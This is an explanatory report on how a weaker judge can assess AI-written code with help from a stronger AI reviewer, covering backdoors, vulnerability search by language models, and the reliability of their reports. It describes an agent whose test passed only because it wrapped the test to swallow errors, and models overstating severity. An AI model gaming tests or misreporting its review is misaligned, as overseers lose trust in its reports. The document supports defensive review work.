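# Finding vulnerabilities and backdoors in code one cannot fully check, and deciding whether to run it

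## What a judge can and cannot check in code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a program, or a change to one, before anyone uses it. For most of the history of software, the reviewer was a colleague who could have written the same code and could follow it, given time. This report considers a different case, in which an AI system has written a 3,600-line change and the reviewer has an hour to check it, or one second per line. A second AI model, which is better at reading code than the reviewer, has read the whole change and reports that it is fine. The reviewer must now approve or reject the change.

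A *weak judge* is a person or model that must decide whether to run code it cannot fully verify. A model in this role is usually a small one that its operators trust more than the system that wrote the code. A more capable model, the *strong reviewer*, examines the code and reports to the judge. The report helps, but the judge cannot fully verify it either, because that would mean redoing the review.

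### Three questions inside "is it fine?"

Asking whether code is "fine" combines three questions: whether it contains a flaw, whether someone hid something in it, and whether it is safe to run on this machine with these data. Each requires different evidence, so a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

The flaws of most concern are *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws, intentional or not, that let someone make a program do what its owner does not allow. The natural evidence for a vulnerability is a demonstration that a particular input makes the program do something forbidden.

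A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone put into a program on purpose, and its *trigger* is the input or condition that activates it. Wysopal and Eng, in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, describe backdoors as ways of getting past a password check or another security control. In *Backdoors* (2018), which tries to define the term rigorously, Thomas and Francillon point out that exploiting an ordinary vulnerability puts the program into a state nobody designed, whereas a backdoor can be normal, working code. Showing that code does something surprising therefore doesn't settle whether anyone intended it. To judge intent, Thomas and Francillon turn to evidence such as the log of who changed which lines, or the differences between successive versions.

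Whether code is safe to run depends on where it runs as well as on the code itself. A program with a bad flaw can do little harm on a machine that holds nothing of value and has no network connection. On the wrong computer, a disk-erasing program can do a lot of harm even if it has no flaws. Judging the risk therefore takes evidence about what the program can reach. One way to control this is a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a running program can read, change or contact. A sandbox can make it reasonable to run code that nobody has managed to clear, but only if the code can do its job inside the sandbox.

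### Two functions that pass their tests

Two textbook Python functions illustrate the differences. The first belongs to a service that stores all its customers' notes in one long list, with ten places per customer and numbering that starts from zero. The program has already established which customer is asking.

```python
SLOTS = 10    # each customer owns ten places

def read_note(notes, customer, slot):
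    """Return one of this customer's own notes."""
    if customer < 0:
        raise ValueError("no such customer")
    start = customer * SLOTS
    position = start + slot
    return notes[position]
```

The second decides whether a keypad opens a locker. Codes have sixteen digits.

```python
def may_open(lockers, number, code):
    """Return True if this is the locker's code."""
    if number not in lockers:
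        return False
    if code == lockers[number]:
        return True
    if code == 7305918264401127:
        return True
    return False
```

`read_note` and `may_open` both pass the tests a programmer would run. For `read_note`, the programmer would request a few existing notes, perhaps customer 3's first and last, and compare the results with what the service stored. For `may_open`, the programmer would try a right code, a wrong code and a locker that doesn't exist.

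Both functions are nevertheless broken. `read_note` lacks a bounds check, a line that refuses any slot number outside 0 to 9. Customer 3 owns positions 30 to 39, so if customer 3 requests slot 10, the function reads position 40, which holds customer 4's first note. In `may_open`, the third comparison lets anyone who knows one number open every locker in the building.

Thomas and Francillon break a backdoor into four parts, all present in the locker function. The input source is the keypad, the trigger is the comparison with the fixed number, the payload (the code that the trigger sets off) is the line that returns "True", and the privileged state is an open locker. Their definition also requires that the backdoor be in the actual program and known to the developer, but not expected by the user. A purely accidental flaw is unknown to the developer as well.

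However, nobody can tell from these lines what the developer had in mind. The extra branch may be a convenience that an engineer used during installation and forgot to remove, which is how manufacturers often explain such branches when someone finds them in their products. The missing check looks like the most common mistake in programming, but a careful saboteur might leave out exactly that line. So for both functions, a judge can answer the first question firmly but not the second.

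### One witness against any number of searches

Suppose the strong reviewer reports that `read_note` can leak other people's notes, and attaches the request "customer 3, slot 10". The judge can confirm the flaw by running the request on a test copy and seeing customer 4's note, without trusting the reviewer or understanding how the reviewer found it. The request is a *witness*, a concrete item that shows a flaw is real and is easier to check than to find. One witness is enough to establish the flaw, even if a thousand later tests pass.

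Nothing comparable exists for the claim that the code has no flaw. The locker function has 10<sup>16</sup> possible codes, so a billion random tries have about one chance in ten million of hitting the secret number. Trying every code at a million a second would take some 317 years. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the study of programming, called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs. He proposed that programmers develop a proof of correctness together with the program.

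The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception to this rule. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing every one of them does prove it correct. With four-digit codes, ten thousand tries per locker would expose the extra branch or rule it out, provided the function's answer depended only on the locker and the code. But a real program also reads files, the clock and messages from other machines, which soon creates more combinations than a computer could test. Better tools can't remove this limit altogether, because no general procedure can decide such questions for every possible program.

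The obvious alternative to testing is reading the code. Anyone who reads the nine lines of `may_open` will notice the fixed number, which a billion tests would probably miss. Examining a program without running it is called a *static check*, and both people and software can do it. Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2014) list static analysis beside testing, proofs and human review, with the warning that none of them alone can guarantee quality. In a program of several thousand lines, the odd branch would be harder to notice, because it would sit among many harmless comparisons with fixed numbers and its author would probably disguise it.

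Thomas and Francillon observe that most documented backdoors are about this simple, with a fixed password or similar value as the trigger. This is mildly encouraging, but documented backdoors are only those that someone has found, mostly by laborious manual work, and undiscovered ones may not resemble them.

### What a clean report is worth

A search that finds no flaws is evidence that the code has none, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. *Recall*, the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports, measures this likelihood. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real, so it measures how reliable the reports are. A report of a flaw that does not exist is a *false alarm*.

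A model's reports of backdoors can have high precision but poor recall. In a small experiment, Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, planted 11 backdoors in a Python program of about 500 lines without making its ordinary tests fail, then had a small open model look for them. In the simplest set-up, the model caught 6 of the 11, a recall of 54.5 percent, with a precision of 100 percent. A judge who checked those reports would have confirmed every one but learned nothing about the other five backdoors. Stricter coding rules and a tool for looking up documentation raised recall to 90.9 percent, with a precision of 95.7 percent. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and an earlier version with a different prompt reversed the ranking of the set-ups, but the point about precision doesn't depend on that ranking.

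A bare verdict can carry even less information. "Looks fine" is informative only to the extent that the reviewer would have written something else about the broken version. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on pairs of real Python functions, one with a known vulnerability and one with the repair. When the models had to write "yes" or "no", they gave both functions the same answer in 72 to 97 percent of pairs. These models were fairly small, so their figures should not be applied to the strongest reviewers of late 2026.

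There is also a practical reason why a reviewer may leave suspicions out of its report. People stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained its code reviewer with this in view, and accepted somewhat lower recall in return for reports that engineers would trust. They want the reviewer to offer findings for which this quantity is high:

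(chance the finding is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a missed bug does an hour's worth of damage, checking a finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does another twenty minutes' worth of damage. A finding that is 80 percent likely to be right then scores 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes and belongs in the report, while one that is 20 percent likely to be right scores 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 and stays out. That is sensible for everyday bugs, but if the flaw could do ten hours' worth of damage, the 20 percent finding scores 120 − 10 − 16 = 94, and leaving it out would be a bad mistake. So a judge who reads a clean report needs to know what figures the reviewer's makers assumed. Trębacz and colleagues name over-reliance as a serious risk of their own tool, since teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

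### Which code did the reviewer read?

People usually use "the code" to mean the *source code*, the text that programmers and AI systems write, but computers mostly run something built from it. *Build scripts* are the instructions that gather the source files, fetch components from elsewhere and turn them all into a program. For languages such as C, the result is a *compiled binary*, a file of machine instructions that few people can read easily.

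A clean review of the source code supports a conclusion about the binary only if the binary was built from that source and the build process added nothing. The XZ Utils backdoor, discovered in 2024, entered a widely used compression tool partly through its build files. Static checks can work on either source or binary, as Wysopal and Eng describe. Source code keeps the names and comments that help a reader, while the binary is closer to what will run. A judge told that code is "fine" should find out whether that verdict concerns the source or the binary, and whether anyone looked at the build scripts.

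### More code, and fewer people reading it

These limits are not new, but a judge now runs into them more often. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. It cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to read those lines.

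The most detailed figures come from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026, during which management set out to double each engineer's output with AI. The study counts pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for approval before they join the main program.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
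|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, and most of the extra work was approvals without comments. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other companies may have changed less.

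The evidence from open-source software is more mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from the code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did occur. Bodkin and colleagues found that in prominent AI projects, the review rate held steady at about 80 percent for changes with no detectable AI use but dropped below 30 percent for accounts that submit changes in bulk. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' changes merged without review has been falling steadily. Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25 percent of their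 bug fixes.

He and colleagues checked whether the less thorough reading had done any harm by measuring the share of changes that developers later reversed, and that share stayed flat. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but poor evidence about vulnerabilities and backdoors. Developers reverse a change when they notice something wrong with it, and `read_note` and `may_open` would both have kept working for every honest customer.

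## Searching the code with a stronger model

Flaws like the missing check in `read_note` can remain in popular software for decades, but strong models now find many of them with little guidance. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that by October 2026 an unreleased model had found critical vulnerabilities in some of the most widely used browsers and operating systems.

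### The basic search

The procedure is fairly simple. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they searched open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models:

1. The researchers set up a container, a closed-off environment that holds the project's source code and a running copy of the program. It has no connection to the Internet or to other systems.
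2. They ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the Internet or checks users' identities gets a 5.
3. Starting with the highest-rated files, they assign a separate copy of the model to each one. The request is a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
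4. The model reads the code, guesses what could go wrong and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this as often as it likes, adding debugging code where that helps.
5. It finishes either by stating that it found no bug or by writing a report, with an input that demonstrates the flaw and instructions for reproducing it.
6. Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pursue.

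The request gives no hint about what kind of flaw to look for. Assigning each copy a different file makes it less likely that hundreds of copies will report the same bug. A bug report from step 5 includes a witness, while a statement that there is no bug does not.

Because the model decides what to try next, it can change tactics partway through a search. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes an earlier model's search of GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. After testing with random data and manual analysis both found nothing, the model turned to the project's record of past changes, which led it to a flaw.

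Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors as the program runs, so the model quickly gets feedback on whether its guess was right. Such a tool would never flag `read_note`, because customer 4's note is a valid item in the list and reading it only breaks the service's rule about who may see what.

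### Bugs that don't cause crashes

A *logic bug* violates a rule, or *invariant*, that a particular program should follow, such as "customers see only their own notes". Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to search for logic bugs. A general-purpose oracle, such as AddressSanitizer, detects errors in any program. No such oracle exists for logic bugs, because each program has its own rules and programmers often don't write them down.

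The researchers tested the methods on 21 known bugs made public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression tool zstd and one from Brotli, another compression tool. The model received the source code from before each fix, but not the fix itself (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and scoring happened only after the run ended.

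A bug counted as rediscovered if a submitted input made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. If `read_note` had been in the test, "customer 3, slot 10" would have counted because a repaired version would refuse the request, but "customer 3, slot 4" would not, because both versions would return the same note. The team ran each method three times per bug and counted each rediscovery once. In the blind trials the model had only the source code, while in the informed trials the researchers also told it which rule the bug violated.

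*Agentic code review* is similar to the basic search above. The model reads the source, guesses where a rule might fail, and looks for an input that breaks that rule.

In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to show, step by step, that the program always obeys its rule, but no proof-checking software verifies the argument. A step that fails points to a possible bug. For `read_note`, the model would have to show that customer *c* can only reach positions 10*c* to 10*c* + 9. The function reads position 10*c* + *slot*, so *slot* must be between 0 and 9. No line of the function guarantees this, and slot 10 is a counterexample.

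*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. In the study, the model supplied checks for the fuzzer. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. An engine works through the program and collects the conditions the input must meet to follow each path. A solver then looks for values that meet those conditions and break the rule. For `read_note`, the solver would solve 10*c* + *slot* ≥ 10*c* + 10 and get *slot* ≥ 10.

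With Claude Mythos 5, the four methods rediscovered the following numbers of bugs, out of 21:

| Method | Source code only | Also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution driven by the model | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

The 13 for symbolic execution overstates the method's contribution. According to Pogorelec, the model found those bugs by reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. So nearly all the successes in the table came from a model reading and reasoning about code.

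In the blind test, agentic review found 11 of the 21 bugs, a recall of 52 percent, with three attempts per bug. With so few bugs, its lead over informal proofs could easily be chance. The test also doesn't measure precision, because a model could submit 999 useless inputs without penalty. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule, but some could have been lucky guesses. Guessing probably doesn't explain many of the 11, though, because fuzzing relies heavily on luck and found only one bug even with the rule.

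### Why it helps to know the rule

Finding a logic bug involves reaching the faulty behaviour and recognising it as faulty. A fuzzer would reach the fault in `read_note` almost at once, by asking for slot 10, but it would receive an ordinary note and move on. One extra line, placed just before the function returns, would change that:

```python
assert start <= position < start + SLOTS
```

This is an *assertion*, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. It turns a silent violation into a crash, which any fuzzer can detect.

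Even with an assertion that only a locker's own code may open that locker, a fuzzer would almost never generate the secret number needed to reach the fault in `may_open`. A model can detect from the function's source that the third comparison breaks the rule. Symbolic execution would also find the fault easily, since the condition for entering the branch contains the number. It is harder to use on larger programs because each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths, so thirty in a row can produce over a billion.

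The problem of unknown rules long predates language models. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues called it a major obstacle to finding errors in real systems. They inferred programmers' beliefs from the code and looked for contradictions. For example, if one line uses an object and the next checks whether it exists, the programmer seems to have believed two incompatible things. A language model in the blind trials has the same task, but it can also use names, comments and a general sense of what a database or an image library is for.

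Inferred rules can help a fuzzer too. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a model adds the rules it has inferred to the program as assertions, and a fuzzer then tries to break them. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34 to 370 percent more bugs than leading model-based systems. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's informed trials, where fuzzing found only one bug, but the two projects used different sets of bugs. Code-Augur's fuzzer also counts getting closer to a violation as progress, so it doesn't depend on reaching one by chance.

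In the informed results, the researchers already knew each bug and supplied exactly the rule it violated, so a judge shouldn't expect the same results in practice. A judge with a new program doesn't know which rule is broken, and would have to list many and hope that the right one is among them. Still, writing such a list may be one of the most useful things a weak judge can do, because it takes knowledge of what the program is for. Someone who can't follow the code may still know that no customer should see another's notes. The developer Category Labs reports some practical support for this in *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. In its trials, several bugs that had escaped ordinary review became apparent once its engineers had written precise specifications of what the systems must or must not do.

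### Newer models and remembered bugs

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method. Anthropic ran blind agentic review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Opus 4.5 five, Mythos 5 11 and Mythos 5.2 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) adds that Opus 5.5 found 13. For bugs like these, a "no bug found" result from Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have been almost no evidence that the code was free of them, while the same result from Mythos 5.2 would be moderate evidence.

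Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the bugs and their fixes were public and a newer model may have seen them in training. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Antipov reports that the newer models remembered some of them. The rise from 1 to 15 therefore probably overstates how much better the models have become at searching unfamiliar code. Memory affects the comparison between the four methods less, since all four used the same model.

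Bugs outside the test set are better evidence that the models can find logic bugs without remembering them. The models found 316 such bugs in the old versions of the four projects. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127 to the developers. A separate search found previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, the open-source chip-security project Caliptra, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler.

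### Tests for a general property

A model can also turn its guesses about a program's rules into tests that run automatically. An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether customer 3's first note comes back correctly. A *property-based test* states something that should hold for every input of a certain kind, and a tool then searches for an exception. With Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python, a test of `read_note` could look like this:

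```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

# ten customers; each "note" is just its owner's number
notes = [place // SLOTS for place in range(100)]

@given(st.integers(0, 9), st.integers(0, 99))
def test_own_notes_only(customer, slot):
    try:
        owner = read_note(notes, customer, slot)
    except (ValueError, IndexError):
        return    # refusing the request is fine
    assert owner == customer
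```

Hypothesis tries different customers and slots until the last line fails, then simplifies the failing example. Here it should arrive at customer 0 and slot 10. The programmer doesn't have to think of slot 10, which helps because someone who forgot that case when writing the function would probably forget it when writing the tests.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes such tests. It reads code along with its documentation and the functions that call it, and proposes properties that this material strongly supports. One common type is the round trip, in which decoding an encoded value should return the original. The agent then writes and runs the tests. When one fails, it assesses whether the code or the test is at fault, and either corrects the test or writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the problem.

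The agent also has to examine the tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

The researchers ran the agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They chose 30 by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent ran for about 137 hours and produced 984 reports, at a cost of $5,474, or $5.56 per report. For instance, it found that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

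In a sample of 50 reports, 56 percent described valid bugs. Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug from this rate. They drew the sample from the top 80 percent of reports by score, so the cost per valid bug across all 984 reports was probably a little higher. The bugs were of all kinds, and most were probably not vulnerabilities. Maaz and colleagues expect developers who know their own code to do better by pointing the agent at the right places.

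Some of the false alarms came from wrong guesses about the rules the code was supposed to follow. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. It was sensible to infer that the date should always be a Sunday, and only someone who knew what the function was for could tell that this rule didn't apply.

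### Choosing how to search

The basic search covers a whole project, but a judge often has to rule on a single change. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes how an agent at the database company Materialize examines every pull request that is ready for review, in a fresh session each time. Searching each change can catch a bug before it reaches the main program, and there is much less new code to read.

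The disadvantage of reviewing only changes is that some are dangerous only in combination with older code. Carlini and colleagues found a vulnerability of this kind in FFmpeg, a program for processing video. The mistake dated from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. A reviewer who read only the lines that changed in 2010 could easily have missed it. An agent that reviews a change therefore needs access to the rest of the project, and even if every change in a series passes review, the project as a whole may still contain a vulnerability.

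Another choice is whether the reviewer may run the code or only read it. Reading alone can be quite effective, judging by the 13 bugs found in the symbolic-execution trial, and it carries no risk of triggering something harmful. But a reviewer that can't run the program can't test its guesses, and its reports are harder for a weak judge to check. A reviewer that does run it is executing code nobody has approved yet, which is a good reason to isolate the container.

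Fuzzing is still worthwhile despite its poor results on logic bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to check new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep is a model-based agent that reviews new changes daily, and Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37.

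Only about 25 percent of these bugs appeared in both systems' reports. This way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap, and Groß estimated it at roughly 60 percent after further experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Either way, each system could find many bugs that the other could not, so Groß recommends using both. Fuzzing probably did so much better here because Fuzzilli is a specialised tool and many flaws in V8 cause crashes, which a fuzzer can detect without being given the program's rules.

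Running the model more times also raises the chance of finding a bug. If a single run has a 30 percent chance of finding a certain bug, and the runs are independent, three runs have a chance of 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66 percent, and ten have a chance of about 97 percent. The gain can be smaller in practice because the model may make the same mistake about a piece of code in every run.

Carlini and colleagues ran a model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. Their most critical finding was a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so someone who paid for only a handful would probably have missed it.

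The cost per finding varies too widely for an average to mean much. The OpenBSD search produced several dozen other findings, which works out at a few hundred dollars each, but many were presumably minor. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be severe.

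Prices also change quickly. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) searched for errors in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and warned that such a search can cost $10,000 in an afternoon. Lebar estimated, with very large error bars, that within days of publication a newer model and a new working mode had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth.

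Checking the reports may also cost more than the search. The $9.93 per valid bug in the Python experiment covered only the model. When Maaz and colleagues later hired experts to check the most important reports, the review took an average of one hour per bug.

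## Confirming the flaws it reports

Spending an hour of expert time on each report is manageable for a dozen reports, but not for the thousands a strong reviewer can produce. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a *candidate* as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability that no one has checked yet.

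Checking a candidate and getting it fixed takes roughly six steps:

1. Reproduce the witness.
2. Confirm that the flaw lets someone do something the program's owner does not allow.
3. Make sure that nobody has already reported or fixed it.
4. Rate its severity.
5. Report it to the project's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code.
6. Fix it, and check that the fix works.

For its scan, Anthropic had six outside security firms do most of the checking and write the reports. A weak judge can often do the first step alone. The second and fourth steps depend on both the program's code and how people use it.

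### Reproducing the witness

The judge reproduces a witness by running it against an unmodified copy of the program. The judge should do this in a sandbox, because the witness comes from a reviewer the judge can't fully verify.

Confirming reported flaws removes many false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 only read the browser's code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. In Mozilla's current system, the model builds and runs a test case for each suspected flaw, which filters out those it can't reproduce.

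A successful reproduction proves different things depending on the kind of witness. A crash under a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer proves that the program misused memory on that input, but not that an attacker could supply the input or achieve anything beyond the crash. Some of Mozilla's witnesses also assume that an attacker has already taken over the code inside the sandbox where Firefox displays web pages. When the model looks for a way out of the sandbox, it may alter that code. The flaws it finds this way are real, but an attacker would need a second flaw to use them.

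A failing test proves that the program broke the rule written into the test, but not that the program was supposed to follow that rule, as with the Easter dates that didn't fall on a Sunday.

A third kind of witness is an input whose output changes after a patch is applied. This proves that the patch affects that input, but not that the patched version is correct. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the Internet, once received a report whose suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

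### Bug or vulnerability?

Suppose another part of the notes service refuses any slot number outside 0 to 9 before it calls `read_note`. A judge who calls the function directly with "customer 3, slot 10" will still see customer 4's note, but no customer can get that input to the function. The missing check in `read_note` is a bug worth fixing, since someone might later remove the outer check, but it isn't yet a vulnerability. To decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, the judge has to find out who can send the input and what the program is meant to guarantee them.

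Models often report flaws as confirmed when they are not vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, received a report from someone who had run Mythos Preview on curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

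A larger batch, of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, arrived in November 2026 from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that sign up. By Stenberg's count, the maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and rejected the backwards one entirely.

The precision of that batch was therefore 11 percent if only vulnerabilities count, but 91 percent if any genuine problem does. The first figure is low partly because curl had recently decided to stop treating far-fetched problems as vulnerabilities. The second is much higher than a year earlier, when Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reported that only about 15 percent of 809 issues from two other AI tools had led to confirmed problems. The tools and the batches differ, so the comparison is rough, but false alarms where nothing at all was wrong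 seem to have become much rarer. Stenberg thinks that AI tools, like people, are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

### Duplicates

One mistake can cause crashes in several places, so separate searches may report it several times. If nobody notices the duplicates before the reports are sent, the maintainers have to sort them out. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered its count of reports sent to maintainers, mainly because many had turned out to duplicate its other findings.

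Counting CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, doesn't solve this problem because projects use them differently. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs under three CVE numbers when it released Firefox 150, while some single findings on Anthropic's list have two numbers each.

### How many candidates were real?

By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates and confirmed 1,726, a precision of 90.8 percent. The model had rated 1,752 of the reviewed candidates high or critical, and Anthropic counted 1,587 of those as real, or 90.6 percent. Some accounts mistakenly give 1,752 as the total number reviewed.

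Accounts also disagree about the number of projects. Help Net Security says 281 were scanned, but Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the dashboard's wording from that time, which gives 281 as the number of projects that had received reports. The scan covered more than 1,000.

The table compares the May counts from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* with the latest counts, from November, on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the programme. The November counts include findings from other Claude models.

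| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

"Confirmed" has a generous meaning here that includes real bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that users can't normally reach. Under this definition, many of the 36 ordinary bugs in curl might have counted as confirmed. Anthropic itself calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, although fixes take a long time.

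The 90.8 percent may also be too high for the candidates that nobody has reviewed, because the firms didn't draw a random sample. By May, people had checked about 28 percent of the candidates that the model rated high or critical, but fewer than 1 percent of the rest. If the model gives high ratings to candidates with good evidence, the unreviewed ones will contain a higher share of false alarms. Some candidates are also only hypotheses, which may be confirmed less often than crashes.

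However, subtracting the May figures from the November ones shows that the firms reviewed 4,476 more candidates and confirmed 4,283 of them, or nearly 96 percent. So precision didn't fall as they reviewed more candidates. But they were still prioritizing the most severe findings, and newer models had produced some of the candidates, so this doesn't settle what share of the unreviewed candidates are real flaws.

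The firms hadn't reviewed 21,119 of the candidates by May. About 1,900 of these are false alarms if 90.8 percent are real, and about 10,560 are if only half are real. Nobody can tell which ones without checking, so every candidate has to be checked either way. At one hour each, that would take 21,119 hours, or more than ten person-years. Finding each real flaw would take about 1.1 hours of checking at the higher rate and two hours at the lower one.

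The backlog has grown. Between May and November, the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while the models added about 91. By November, 31,590 candidates had not had outside review.

### Rating severity

People use severity ratings to decide which flaws to deal with first, so errors in the ratings can waste their time. Help Net Security reports a check of 27 findings from the scan that had received CVE numbers, based on data that the software supply-chain company Echo compiled. The check compared the model's ratings with independent scores and the maintainers' ratings.

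| Severity | Model's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 27 ratings were wrong, and 13 of those were too high. Only one of the eight Critical ratings held up.

One of the others concerned Temporal, a system for running long, multi-step jobs called workflows. Temporal divides its users into separate areas, and the flaw let someone in one area interfere with workflows in another, much like the flaw in `read_note`. The model rated the Temporal flaw Critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, which is Low. According to Help Net Security, an attacker would need to have a privileged internal credential already. NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that the attacker would have to know or guess the identifiers of particular workflows.

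In another case, the model rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as Critical. An outside firm lowered the rating to High and MinIO's maintainers lowered it to Medium, because the attacker would already need a top-level credential and could only read data.

In both cases, the model found a real flaw but overestimated how easily someone could exploit it or how much they would gain. The model lacked information about how people deploy the software and who holds which credentials, which is hard to work out from source code. A weak judge may know more about this than the strong reviewer. Someone who can't follow Temporal's code may still know that everyone with access to a particular installation works for the same company.

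A sample of 27 is small, but larger samples show the same tendency. In May, Anthropic reported that of the 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical, 1,094 (62.4 percent) were real and deserved such a rating. Someone who trusted these ratings without checking them would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

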